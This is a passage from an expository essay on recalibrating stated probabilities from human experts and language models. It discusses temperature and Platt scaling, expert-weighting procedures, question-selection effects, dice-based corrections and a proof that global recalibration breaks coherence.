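The observer therefore halves the expert's log-odds, exactly as a temperature of 2 does for a yes/no answer. When the expert states 0.95 (log-odds of 2.94), the observer's probability is 0.813 (log-odds of 1.47). In general, it follows from the formulas of Lindley and colleagues that the observer multiplies x by the difference between the two means divided by the variance (here 4/8).

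The derivation doesn't involve what the expert believes. He may be sincere, in which case his credence is 0.95 and he is overconfident. Or his credences may be perfectly calibrated, and he doubles their log-odds whenever he speaks. Let his true log-odds have means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 2. An observer who could see them would multiply them by 2/2 = 1, so they are calibrated. Doubling a quantity doubles its mean and quadruples its variance, so the log-odds he states have means of +2 and −2 and a variance of 8, as before. To recover his credence from a statement of 0.95, the observer halves its log-odds of 2.94, which gives a probability of 0.813 again.

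There are other possibilities. The expert might exaggerate by less than double and also be somewhat overconfident. Or he might have calibrated credences and no tendency to exaggerate, but report them with a lot of random error. The table shows one example of each.

| Expert | True log-odds: means and variance | How he reports them | Credence behind a stated 0.95 | Observer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
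| Sincere and overconfident | ±2, variance 8 | unchanged | 0.95 | 0.813 |
| Calibrated, exaggerates | ±1, variance 2 | multiplied by 2 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| Overconfident, exaggerates a little | ±1.33, variance 3.56 | multiplied by 1.5 | 0.877 | 0.813 |
| Calibrated, reports with random error | ±2, variance 4 | plus an error of variance 4 | 0.813 on average | 0.813 |

The four experts all state each probability as often as one another when the claim is true, and likewise when it is false, so we can't tell them apart from a record of statements and outcomes, however long. From such a record we can learn only p(q | A), which depends on both how well the expert judges the world and how faithfully he reports his judgements. Many different combinations of the two give the same result. In the case of random error, 0.813 is the expert's average credence over all the occasions when he says 0.95, not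 the credence behind any particular statement. On about a third of those occasions, his credence is below 0.62 or above 0.98.

Lindley and colleagues identify the assumption that connects the two approaches. The investigator can use his estimate of the expert's true probability for A as his own probability, provided that he would adopt the true probability if he knew it. He would adopt it from an expert whose credences are calibrated, but he would still reduce the sincere, overconfident expert's true probability from 0.95 to 0.813. So anyone who infers a subject's credence from a calibration curve assumes that the subject's credences are calibrated and that the errors are only in the reporting.

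The comparison with a thermometer hides this assumption, because the technician checks the thermometer against temperature, which is what it measures. The analyst checks the expert's statements against outcomes, but on the internal reading the statements measure the expert's credences. To do what the technician does, the analyst would need an independent way to measure those credences, such as watching which bets the expert accepts.

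### The listener's own opinion

The agreement on 0.813 also depends on the observer having started at even odds. An observer who already thought the claim 80% likely would add 1.39 to the 1.47 and arrive at 0.95, while one who had thought it 20% likely would arrive at 0.52, even though both heard the same expert and agree about his record. *Calibration and the Expert Problem*, a 1986 paper in *Management Science*, suggests that calibration cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker who will use the expert's probability.

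When an analyst fits a map to a calibration set, the share of true claims in the set replaces the observer's prior. In the example above, Platt scaling would give a slope a of 1/2 and an intercept b equal to the log-odds of that share. If 80% of the claims were true, and the expert's statements about true and false claims were distributed as before, the fitted map would turn his 0.95 into 0.95. The expert's opinion is the same for both calibration sets, so on this account the corrected number cannot be a property of the expert alone.

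A defender of the internal approach can answer that the observers might all accept that the expert's credence is 0.813 and then combine it with different evidence of their own. They would have to avoid counting the same evidence twice, though. Simon French, a decision theorist whose comments Lindley and colleagues discuss, pointed out that an investigator and an expert who have tended to agree in the past may also agree now, and Lindley and colleagues suggest that shared data could explain this. If the expert's 0.95 already reflects the fact that 80% of such claims are true, an observer shouldn't count that fact again.

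### Whether there is a true probability to recover

The internal approach needs π to exist. Lindley and colleagues are guarded about this. They write that the subject has a set of coherent probabilities "in some sense", and they put "true" in quotation marks. They also admit that π is harder to measure than a length. A surveyor can measure the same distance many times and average out the errors, but a person asked the same question twice will probably remember the earlier answer. (This obstacle is smaller for a language model, since a user can put the same question to it repeatedly in fresh conversations. But averaging removes only random error. If the model exaggerates every time, its average answer exaggerates too.)

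They describe their approach as a compromise between a rationalist position, which assumes that people are coherent, and an empiricist one, which denies that they are. In their model, a person consists of a fallible subject and a coherent investigator. They raise an obvious objection themselves, asking why the investigator should be coherent if people are fallible, and why a person with access to a coherent investigator gives inconsistent answers. They reply that coherence has to be assumed somewhere to avoid an infinite regress, and that people can often detect and repair their own inconsistencies when they reflect more, perhaps with paper and pencil. This makes π sound more like an opinion the subject would reach if he thought harder than one he already has.

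There may be more than one such opinion. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, describe a US defence official who had to estimate the number of Soviet soldiers in Eastern Europe. He could multiply the number of installations by the soldiers at each, update an extensive count from the year before, or scale up a reliable figure for one part of Poland. The methods gave him quite different probability distributions, which pointed to different decisions. Brown and Lindley ask whether everything in such a person's head supports a single right conclusion. They note that incoherent judgements can be made coherent in indefinitely many ways, and that decision theory alone gives no way to choose between them. To choose, they turn to further judgements, such as how much each answer would be likely to shift if the official thought about it more. If those judgements leave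 several reconciliations equally good, there is no single π for a correction to recover.

Phillips (1970), in *The 'true probability' problem*, had gone further and urged scientists to give up the idea of a "true" or "objective" probability. In his view, internal decision processes translate a person's feelings of uncertainty into a numerical response. Memory, experience, social norms and personality can affect the feelings, the translation, or both. He concludes that "a probability cannot be wrong", though it can be more or less closely related to features of the task.

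He mainly argues against the idea of a correct probability in the world, but his account also raises a difficulty for the internal approach. If a number first appears when the subject translates a feeling into a response, the analyst has no earlier number to recover. The analyst could say at most that 0.813 would have been a better translation of the same feeling, where "better" means closer to the observed frequencies, which the analyst knows and the subject didn't. The external approach is unaffected, because a listener can learn from a response whatever produced it.

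### A forecast the expert might not recognise

An overconfident expert who said 0.95 might accept 0.813 as closer to what he had meant. It is much harder to imagine an expert accepting the correction in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) in this way. The paper uses data from Cooke's study of the danger that space debris poses to crewed spaceflight. Experts estimated how many objects large enough to track by radar were put into orbit in each of 26 years. For each year, an expert gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, so the outer two formed a 90% interval. A calibrated expert would expect two or three of the 26 true values to fall outside his intervals. For the paper's example expert, 18 did, twelve below the interval and six above.

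Their correction multiplies the expert's median by one factor and stretches the distances from the median to the lower and upper limits by two others. They gave all three factors vague prior distributions and updated them on the 26 results. The typical values were 0.41 for the median, 2.07 for the lower distance and 7.73 for the upper one. The expert's medians were about two and a half times too high, and his upper limits were far too close to them.

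They then applied the correction to a new forecast:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the expert | 572 | 712 | 865 |
| After correction | 2 | 335 | 1,490 |

The interval is now about five times as wide, and the new median is far below the expert's old lower limit. He had given a 5% chance that the number would be under 572, and the corrected forecast puts that chance above 50%. On the internal reading, he thought all along that the number would probably be below 572 but said the opposite. The only support for this in the data is his errors, which ordinary misjudgement explains just as well. The corrected 5th percentile of 2 is even harder to attribute to the expert. A simple application of the three factors could have produced a negative number of objects, so the algorithm concentrates probability near zero instead. That feature comes from the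 programming and would match anyone's opinion only by coincidence.

The expert could look at his record and adopt the corrected forecast, but he would then be changing his mind. Clemen and Lichtendahl call the corrected distribution the expert's "unbiased distribution", which suggests the internal approach. Their calculation, though, uses only his statements and the outcomes, and it is meant to help a decision maker.

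They also correct experts who have no record. Their preferred version of the method treats each expert's three factors as draws from a common population, which it estimates from all seven experts in the study. If a new expert states percentiles of 400, 450 and 500, the method changes them to 38, 417 and 1,202 before he has answered any question with a known result. The European Central Bank's survey of economic forecasters has a similar problem because its panel changes from one quarter to the next. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, therefore fitted shared corrections, using a parameter that equals 1/T for yes/no questions. A correction estimated from the previous period improved almost four in five forecasts for the current year, but on average it made most of the longer-range forecasts worse.

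A correction based on other experts' mistakes can reveal what this expert thinks if they all share a habit of misreporting their beliefs. Similarly, if every thermometer from one factory reads two degrees too high, checking some of them gives us good reason to correct the rest. But if the experts instead share a habit of overestimating how much they know about space debris, the corrected forecast describes what to expect from people like them rather than what this expert thinks.

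### The expert who expects a correction

In a 1971 paper, the statistician Leonard Savage warned against adjusting experts' judgements without telling them. A client may learn from experience that his expert is too optimistic and temper the expert's judgements accordingly, but if the expert suspects this, Savage wrote, "you and he may well be on the escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl quote the passage.

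Suppose an expert has a credence of 0.95 and knows that his client halves his log-odds. He wants the client to end up at 0.95, so he doubles his log-odds and says 0.997. The client ends up at 0.95, but claims the expert holds with that confidence are still right only 81% of the time. After a while the client notices that halving is no longer enough and divides by four. The expert then quadruples his log-odds and says 0.99999. Eventually his statements are so close to certainty that small differences between them become impossible to express or interpret.

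Clemen and Lichtendahl concede that they have no strong counterargument. They believe that most experts would prefer to be calibrated, and that it should be possible to develop a suitable system for correcting them after the fact. Their belief is reasonable for an expert who wants to be accurate and trusts the analyst. It is less reasonable for one who wants his opinion to prevail, and even an expert who prefers to be calibrated won't accept the correction if he is convinced that his 0.95 was right.

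Savage's scenario is also a case where the internal approach is correct. Once the expert says 0.997 to convey a credence of 0.95, halving the log-odds of his statement recovers that credence, which is as overconfident as it was before. So a correction can recover a subject's credence without improving his calibration, and the reverse is also possible.

### Who answers for the final distribution

Organisations that consult experts about dams, pandemics or nuclear plants have to say whose judgement the final distribution represents. The best-known procedure is Cooke's classical model, which weights experts without changing anyone's probabilities. Experts first answer questions, ten by default, to which the analyst knows or will soon know the answers. For each expert, the analyst tests the hypothesis that the true values fall between the expert's percentiles as often as those percentiles imply,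 and computes how probable a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one would be if the hypothesis were true. The expert's weight is this probability multiplied by a measure of how informative the expert's distributions are, or zero if the probability falls below a cut-off.

The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' own distributions. Cooke calls it the "decision maker", attributing it to a new, artificial participant. In his view, the laws of probability don't determine how to construct it. He compares the task to engineering, since a bicycle obeys Newton's laws but doesn't follow from them. In 53 of 58 studies between 2006 and 2021, the performance-weighted decision maker had a better combined score for accuracy and informativeness than an equally weighted one, when both were scored on the same questions used to set the performance weights.

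Unlike recalibration, this treatment leaves a badly calibrated expert's forecast unchanged and reduces its weight. If the space-debris expert's percentiles are right, his 26 answers have a probability of less than one in 100 billion by Cooke's formula, adapted to three percentiles. Any ordinary cut-off would therefore give his forecast of 572, 712 and 865 no weight, but the forecast would remain his. Cooke also reports that choosing the cut-off to give the best score typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. If only one is left, the decision maker's distribution is that expert's own.

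Cooke also requires that an expert be able to maximise his expected long-run score only by stating what he really believes, a condition that bears on Savage's worry. Otherwise experts would have a reason to tilt their answers towards the result they wanted. The condition protects the link between credence and statement, which the internal approach treats as needing repair.

The US guidelines for earthquake hazard studies are known as SSHAC, after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised them for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In most SSHAC studies, specialists contribute data and argue for particular models, and a separate team of integrators evaluates these contributions and takes intellectual ownership of the resulting distribution. Nobody attributes the distribution to the specialists,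 so those who disagree with it don't have to disown it.

Han and Budescu draw the same line for recalibration. They contrast it with training people to be better calibrated, and stress that it does not involve the judges at all. The users of the forecasts, or analysts working for them, apply the correction afterwards. These conventions establish who is responsible for a number, not who believed it. An expert's credence could happen to equal a distribution that somebody else has taken responsibility for, but none of the procedures needs to claim that it does, and each works equally well if it doesn't.

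Cooke writes that an expert can be a human assessor, a computer code or some combination of the two. Under this definition, a language model and its correcting map could count as one expert on a panel, and the uncorrected model as another. The analyst would weight them separately according to their answers.

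## What the map learns from

An analyst needs an answer key to fit a correcting map to outcomes, and that key depends on which questions he chose. Psychologists came to suspect that the choice of questions explained much of the overconfidence they had measured in people. Economists found a way to correct people's stated probabilities without an answer key.

### The same model on other questions

In the running example, the model gave 0.95 to each of 200 answers and got 162 right, so the fitted temperature was about 2. Suppose the analyst keeps the model but replaces the questions. The model again gives 0.95 to each of 200 answers, but this time it gets 190 right. Its raw probabilities match its accuracy, so the fitted temperature is 1. If the analyst pools the two sets, 352 of the 400 answers are right, or 88%, and the fitted temperature is 1.48.

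Now the model answers a new question and again assigns its answer a probability of 0.95. The recalibrated probability is 0.81 if the analyst fitted the map to the first set, 0.95 if to the second, and 0.88 if to both. The network computes the same logits in all three cases. If the recalibrated probability were the model's credence, the analyst could change that credence without changing the model, just by choosing different calibration questions.

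A defender of the internal approach can reply that the model's credences differed between the two sets, perhaps about 0.81 on the first and 0.95 on the second, even though both came out as 0.95. This is possible, and a probe trained on the network's activations might find the difference. But then the distortion isn't constant, and the analyst relies on a constant distortion when he applies one temperature to every question. The reply also doesn't establish which of the three numbers is right for the new question.

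Suppose a model always distorts its credences in the same way, without random error, so that every report of 0.95 comes from the same credence. If its credences are calibrated on every set of questions, the share of right answers among the 0.95 reports must equal that credence on every set, and the calibration curve can't change. So if the curve changes between sets, either the distortion varies with the questions or the model's credences are miscalibrated on at least one set.

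### A thermometer in the sun

A number can depend on an outside standard and still describe the thing it is attached to. The maker of a mercury thermometer puts the bulb in melting ice and marks the level as 0°C, then puts it in boiling water and marks 100°C. The scale comes from the ice and the water, but later readings give the temperature of the mercury in the bulb. Likewise, an answer key might supply the scale for a model's confidence, and the resulting probability would still belong to the model.

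The thermometer maker's method works because mercury left in melting ice soon reaches the temperature of the ice, so any error must be in the scale. No similar process guarantees that a credence, even a sincere one, will match how often its holder is right.

A thermometer hanging in direct sunlight is a closer comparison. It reads 35°C when the air is at 25°C, and the mercury really is at 35°C. A technician who subtracts 10 degrees gets the air temperature right, but his number no longer describes the mercury. The correction also depends on the weather. On a cloudy day the thermometer needs none, although nobody has altered it. If the temperature fitted to a model's probabilities falls from 2 to 1 when the questions change, the miscalibration looks more like the effect of sunlight than a badly printed scale.

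The technician can tell the two faults apart by moving the thermometer into the shade, where he knows the mercury and the air are equally warm, so any remaining error is in the scale. To do the same, the analyst would need questions on which he already knows the subject's credence.

### Hard tests and easy tests

The correction that people's probabilities need also depends on the questions. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, start from the view that a probability "expresses a purely internal state", so the world contains no correct value to compare it with. Over many questions, though, they found that people were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect. People's confidence fell as the questions got harder, but less than their accuracy did. Across 16 sets of results from the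 paper's own experiments with two-option questions, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 0.65 to 0.86.

Lichtenstein and colleagues gave 50 hard questions to one group and 50 easy ones to another. The calibration curves were essentially the same as for hard and easy questions within a longer test, so the effect did not come from mixing the two. Expertise made no difference once they had allowed for difficulty. Psychology graduate students got 76% right on both psychology and general knowledge questions, and were equally well calibrated on both.

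The same review describes a correcting map much like Platt scaling. It makes the log-odds of a person's stated probability a linear function of the log-odds of the observed frequency, which is Platt's line with the axes swapped. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried mainly about how many questions were needed to fit it. In their simulations, someone who said 0.2 when they should have said 0.35, and 0.8 when they should have said 0.7, had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test.

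The hard–easy effect creates a further problem. A map fitted to the hard test would lower a person's stated confidence, while one fitted to the easy test might raise it. If both maps recovered her credences, she would be exaggerating her confidence on hard questions and understating it on easy ones. To do this, she would have to sense which questions were hard and hide this from the experimenter. A simpler explanation is that she partly failed to notice how hard they were.

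### Who picked the questions

Overconfidence long looked like a fixed trait. Fischhoff (1985) reported in *Prejudices about Bias* that he had reviewed the published attempts to remove it by fixing supposed flaws in the task, such as low stakes, and that none had worked consistently. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that the choice of questions caused the overconfidence.

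Their theory concerns how people arrive at a confidence. If people don't remember which of two German cities is larger, they look for a cue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top German league. When only one of two large West German cities had such a team, that city was the larger one in 91% of pairs. A person who has learned this frequency from experience will choose the city with the team and be 91% confident. That confidence is right for German cities in general, but too high if an examiner has picked pairs where the cue misleads. Quiz writers like such questions. Almost everyone, for instance, wrongly thinks New York is farther north than Rome.

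To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students about all 300 pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

| | General knowledge | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Mean confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
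| Overconfidence, in points | 13.8 | −0.9 |
| Right answers among those given 100% | 72.4% | 90.8% |

If every answer had received the average confidence, the fitted temperature would be about 6 for the general-knowledge questions and about 0.95 for the city questions. This is the changed-questions test with people instead of the model, and one fixed distortion of calibrated credences cannot explain both results. In a second experiment, with 97 new students, overconfidence was 14 to 16 points on general knowledge and 2 to 4 points on random city pairs.

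The city questions were also easier than the general-knowledge ones. When Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, the overconfidence returned. They concluded that it depended on how the questions were selected, not on their subject. However, picking questions because people got them wrong lowers accuracy directly, while confidence falls only as far as people had noticed the difficulty. The comparison therefore shows that selection can produce overconfidence, but not that it did so in the original quiz.

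Peter Juslin used a similar design in 1994. According to *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000), he drew pairs of countries at random from the 13,366 possible pairs and compared them with pairs that volunteers had chosen. The questions covered population, area, life expectancy and three other quantities. Juslin, like Gigerenzer, argued that people's probabilities are accurate when the questions are a random sample from a suitable domain.

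Juslin and two colleagues later argued that the hard–easy effect might be almost entirely an artefact of measurement. For example, on a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing can err only upwards and someone who is certain can err only downwards, so careless answers look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. This can't fully explain the German results, because overconfidence on the general-knowledge questions was much the same when students had a scale from 0% to 100% (though they seldom used the lower half).

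Random sampling also leaves the choice of domain open. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, reanalysed a study in which people stated their confidence before throwing a basketball. Nobody had chosen tricky shots, but the calibration curve still depended on the distance. They estimated that if throws made with 60% confidence went in 60% of the time from one distance, throws made with the same confidence from ten feet farther back would go in only about 39% of the time. In a second study, confidence did not predict success once they had accounted for distance and differences between players. A map fitted to all the throws together would depend on how many the experimenter had scheduled from each distance.

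Analysts who recalibrate language models face the same choice. TruthfulQA consists of trick questions much like the one about New York and Rome, and Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer probabilities were far worse calibrated on it than on ordinary trivia. A correction fitted to TruthfulQA would partly reflect the fact that its questions were designed to mislead, and it is hard to see why that fact should be part of the model's opinion of a question from another source.

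### The students' own correction

Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked the students to estimate how many questions they had got right in each block of 50. On general knowledge, these estimates averaged about one answer too low, although the students' confidence in individual answers implied about seven more right answers than they gave. So the students already had roughly the information an analyst would have taken from the answer key. At the end, they estimated how often they had been right at each level of confidence. They expected 83% of the answers they had given with 91% to 99% confidence to be right, and 82% were.

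Here the subjects themselves turned about 0.95 into 0.83. Since they gave both numbers, the lower one isn't necessarily their real credence. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a question about Bonn brings to mind what the student knows about cities, while a question about the score brings to mind how quizzes usually go. The difference persisted when they told a new group that X% of the answers given X% confidence should be right.

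The students' estimates of their scores were not always more accurate than their confidence in individual answers. On the random city pairs, they underestimated their score by about nine answers in every 50 because they still expected quiz questions. Using those estimates as a correction would have made well-calibrated answers badly underconfident. Critics of this research have also replied that judgements of frequency can have large biases. The students' 0.83 was a judgement about a different question, so replacing 0.95 with it doesn't undo a distortion in how they reported their first judgement.

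### Bets on known chances

Economists became interested in misreporting because the payments they offer people for their probabilities can distort the answers. In *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001), participants reported a percentage R for the probability that a coin was false. They earned 200R − R² points if it was false and 10,000 − R² if it was fair. A person who wants to maximise her expected points should report what she believes, but a cautious person has a reason to move towards 50, because 50 earns 7,500 points either way.

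Sonnemans and Offerman measured each person's distortion by offering the same payoffs as gambles on a ten-sided die. When the chance of the better outcome was 80%, the gamble that matched a report of 80 paid 9,600 or 3,600 points, while the one that matched a report of 70 paid 9,100 or 5,100. The second gamble is less risky but has a slightly lower expected payoff (8,300 against 8,400). Someone who chooses it will presumably also say 70% about a coin when her credence is 80%, so the analyst reads her 70% as 80%. Each participant made nine such choices, at chances from 10% to 90%, and joining the nine points with lines gives a complete correcting map. The maps differed from person to person, and for one participant a report of 70% became 65%.

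The coin task was difficult. A false coin repeated its previous result 70% of the time, and participants saw 20 tosses before answering. A perfect Bayesian would have given an average probability of 45.9%. The participants gave 60.8%, apparently because they saw streaks where there were none, and the correction changed this only to 60.3%. The map was fitted to the participants' own bets, so it left their mistake in place, as it should if the aim is to find out what they believed. A map fitted to outcomes would have removed the mistake by pulling the average down towards 46%.

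*A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) developed this into a general method. According to the instructions, published as *Appendix D*, participants first judged 100 statements about share prices. For each, they saw a graph of a share's price from January to June and gave a probability that the price would end the year in a marked range. Then they judged 20 statements about two ten-sided dice, such as "the outcome is in the range 01-25". The chance of that is plainly 25%, so if a participant says 30%, the analyst learns how she reports a credence of 25% and can correct her answers about shares accordingly. One version of the instructions asked for "a number" and never called it a probability, so only the payoffs gave the answers a meaning.

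The dice do for the analyst what the shade does for the technician. They let him observe both what the subject believes and what the subject says, so they can separate the four hypothetical experts whose records of outcomes were identical:

| Expert | Statement when he knows the chance is 0.813 |
|---|---|
| Sincere and overconfident | 0.813 |
| Calibrated, exaggerates | 0.95 |
| Overconfident, exaggerates a little | 0.90 |
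| Calibrated, reports with random error | varies around 0.813 |

A map fitted to the dice also passes the changed-questions test. If the analyst replaces the share-price questions with easier or harder ones, the correction stays the same, because he didn't use those questions to fit the map.

### What the dice leave open

The method still assumes that people report their opinions about shares in the same way as they report the chances of dice. Caution about money probably affects both. But someone who exaggerates to look well informed has no reason to do so about dice, so her map would not correct for it. As Phillips points out, people may also have to translate a feeling of uncertainty into a number. With dice they already have the number, so their reports about dice can't show how they make that translation.

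Some distortions also cannot be reversed. Offerman and colleagues found that participants reported exactly 50% in 15.3% of cases, when the known chances warranted it in only 5%. If a person says 50% whether the chance is 45%, 50% or 55%, no map can recover which one she had in mind.

Coherence provides a partial check on the correction because the method doesn't use it in the fitting. The probabilities of two separate price ranges should add up to the probability that the price falls in either one. Offerman and colleagues report that the correction reduced violations of this rule but didn't eliminate them. The improvement is evidence that part of the incoherence came from how participants reported their beliefs. The rest could come from a distortion that the dice did not reveal, or from incoherence in the beliefs themselves.

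### Random error and shrunken reports

The expert who reports with random error is harder to correct. To estimate which credence lay behind a report of 0.95, the analyst has to know how often the expert holds each credence, and he can't learn that from the dice. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu proposed in 1994 that such error could explain some or even all of the apparent overconfidence in earlier studies. In their model, as Ariely and colleagues describe it, a judge's statement depends on a base confidence drawn from what she remembers and on an error that varies from one occasion to the next.

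The same error can look like overconfidence or underconfidence. Claims the expert states at 0.95 are true only 81% of the time, because many of those statements exaggerate a lower credence. But if the analyst could collect all the claims in which the expert actually had a credence of 0.88, 88% of them would be true, and the expert's stated probabilities for them would average only about 0.78. Budescu and Johnson distinguish two types of calibration here, one that starts from the judgement and one that starts from the event's probability.

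Erev and his colleagues allow the error to arise both when the judge forms her opinion and when she expresses it. The timing matters for the internal approach. If the error arises when she expresses her opinion, removing it recovers what she thought. If it arises earlier, she may really have been 95% confident at that moment, and removing it gives the opinion she would have had on a more typical occasion.

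Two other theories also treat stated probabilities as altered versions of an underlying one. In the theory called "probability theory plus noise", developed by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, a person estimates the probability of an event by counting remembered examples and misreads each with a small probability d. If the true share of examples is p, the average report is

(1 − 2d)p + d

so a p of 0.9 becomes 0.82 when d is 0.1. The Bayesian sampler, a theory of Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater, leads to the same average by another route. A person imagines a few cases and then deliberately moves the result towards 50%, because a small sample is unreliable.

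An analyst can estimate d without outcomes or dice. Suppose that a person's underlying probabilities are 0.6 for rain, 0.4 for rain with wind and 0.2 for rain without wind. With d = 0.1, her average reports are 0.58, 0.42 and 0.26. The last two should add up to the first, but they exceed it by 0.10, which is exactly d. Subtracting d from each report and dividing by 1 − 2d then gives back 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. (The same sum would work for a language model if its answers to related questions broke the laws of probability in this way.)

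This correction moves probabilities away from 50%, whereas a temperature above 1 moves them towards it. If these theories are right about someone who says 0.95 and is right 81% of the time, her underlying probability is above 0.95, so she is more overconfident than her stated probability suggests. Recalibration would improve her forecasts but take them further from what she believes. The theories may be wrong, since they assume coherent underlying probabilities and a particular kind of noise. But they show that we can't even tell from a bad record whether someone's stated probabilities are more or less extreme than her underlying ones.

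### An urn for a language model

The analyst in the running example could also test the model on known chances, for instance by telling it that an urn holds 81 red balls and 19 blue ones and asking whether a ball drawn at random will be red. If the model gives "yes" 0.81 and "no" 0.19, it reports the known chance without exaggeration, and the temperature of 2 that the analyst fitted to the 200 questions would turn a correct 0.81 into 0.67. If the model instead gives "yes" 0.95, and exaggerates other known chances in a similar way, the analyst finally has some evidence that the model's output distorts its credence.

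The evidence would still be hard to interpret. "Yes" is the better answer to the question about the urn, so a model trained to give the best answer might put nearly all its probability on "yes" even while representing the 81% accurately. Its token probability would then reflect a rule for choosing answers. The analyst would need a reason to think the model applies the same rule, with the same strength, to questions of fact.

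Asking for a percentage avoids this problem, but the model can then copy the 81 from the prompt. The analyst could instead ask for a chance the model has to calculate, such as the chance that two ordinary dice total at least five (30 in 36, or 0.833), but a wrong answer might then be an arithmetic mistake. The analyst could also do without an answer key by fitting the temperature to the pretrained model's probabilities, which requires the separate assumption that post-training changed the reports but not the credences.

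## Whether recalibrated numbers can be anyone's coherent probabilities

An analyst can also examine a correction without an answer key by checking whether the recalibrated numbers obey the laws of probability. They should if they are coherent credences that the model had all along. But a short proof shows that the simplest corrections break those laws whenever the raw numbers obey them.

### Maps that depend only on the number

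Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, consider a correcting map f that replaces every raw probability p with f(p), whatever the claim is about.

Suppose that exactly one of n events will happen, and that someone gives each of them a probability of 1/n. The map turns each probability into f(1/n). If the corrected numbers are coherent, they add up to 1:

n · f(1/n) = 1, so f(1/n) = 1/n

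Now consider the event that one of the first k happens. If the original numbers are coherent, its probability was k/n, and the map turns this into f(k/n). Coherence after the correction requires this to equal the sum of the k corrected parts:

f(k/n) = k · f(1/n) = k/n

So the map leaves every fraction unchanged. If the map never decreases, it must also leave the numbers between fractions unchanged, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to them on both sides. The only never-decreasing map that keeps coherent probabilities coherent is therefore the one that leaves every probability unchanged. Kadane and Fischhoff credit preliminary versions of the result to Kadane and Lichtenstein in 1982, Teddy Seidenfeld in 1985, and Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan in 2005.

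The yes/no version of temperature scaling is a map of this kind. At T = 2 it turns p into √p/(√p + √(1 − p)). Suppose a model gives each of the four horses in a race a 0.25 probability of winning. The map turns each 0.25 into 0.366, so the four probabilities now add up to 1.46. The probability that one of the first two horses wins stays at 0.5, although the separate probabilities for those two horses now add up to 0.73.

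An analyst who compared only claims and their negations would miss this fault, because temperature scaling produces it only with three or more exclusive possibilities. The map turns 0.25 and 0.75 into 0.366 and 0.634, which still add up to 1, and the same is true at any temperature. Platt scaling with a non-zero b fails even with two possibilities. The map from the eight invented questions turns 0.5 into about 0.26, so a claim and its negation, both at 0.5, would then add up to about 0.51.

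Incoherent numbers are costly to act on. Anyone who treated 0.366 as a fair price would pay 1.46 for four tickets, exactly one of which pays 1. The corrected probabilities also score worse than the original ones, since their squared errors add up to 0.80 rather than 0.75 whichever horse wins. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a general theorem linking the coherence of a set of forecasts to whether some rival set is sure to score better. A temperature that improves a model's forecasts on yes/no questions can therefore make its forecasts of the race worse, whichever horse wins.

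### Which assumption to give up

The proof needs four assumptions:

- The correction depends only on the original number.
- The original numbers are coherent.
- The corrected numbers are coherent.
- There are enough equally likely events to work with.

Anyone who accepts a continuous distribution for some quantity, such as a normal distribution for tomorrow's temperature, can get as many equally likely events as the proof requires by dividing its range into intervals.

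It is often sensible for a correction to depend on more than the stated number. Kadane and Fischhoff's first example is a forecaster who predicts rain too often. Like the meteorologist whose "2/3" meant 1/2, he needs one correction for rain and another for dry weather. Their other example is an expert whose ranges are too narrow. She gives a 50% chance that a quantity lies inside her range and a 50% chance that it lies outside. The analyst should lower the first probability and raise the second, but a correction based on the number alone would give both the same new value.

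Being frequencies doesn't seem to guarantee that the corrected numbers are coherent, though Kadane and Fischhoff argue that it does. The frequency for 0.25 comes from every claim that received 0.25, including claims from ordinary yes/no questions. Four horses that each received 0.25 would all be corrected to that frequency, and the four corrected numbers needn't add up to 1. If the analyst had asked only about evenly matched four-horse races, and about every horse in each, exactly a quarter of the claims would have been true, and the calibration curve would lie on the diagonal at 0.25.

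An observer who follows the external approach can stay coherent, because he starts from his own prior and updates on everything the expert said. He might adjust the expert's 0.25 for a horse quite differently from the expert's 0.25 for rain. His correction is then no longer global, because it depends on information that isn't in the expert's number.

The remaining assumption is that the original numbers are coherent, and Kadane and Fischhoff give it up. They conclude that global recalibration makes sense only if the original numbers were not probabilities. This rules out using it on a person whose beliefs are coherent but misinformed. It may still work for someone who only produces numbers on a probability-like scale, although Kadane and Fischhoff doubt that any single translation would, since such responses shift with details of the procedure. People may even express different beliefs when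 they answer in odds instead of probabilities.

This conclusion is consistent with the internal approach, which already treats the original numbers as distorted, but the approach then predicts a particular pattern in those numbers. Suppose a model has coherent credences and doubles the log-odds of each one when it answers. If its credence in each of the four horses is 0.25, it will report 0.10 for each, and the reports will add up to only 0.40. If it reports 0.25 for each horse instead, those reports can't all come from coherent credences distorted in this way. Kadane and Fischhoff note that studies of calibration have rarely checked this kind of consistency.

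### Temperature and the list of options

The theorem doesn't apply to the softmax, because the corrected probability of each option depends on the whole list of options. The corrected probabilities add up to 1 whatever the raw ones are. If all four horses are on one list at 0.25 each, applying a temperature leaves each at 0.25.

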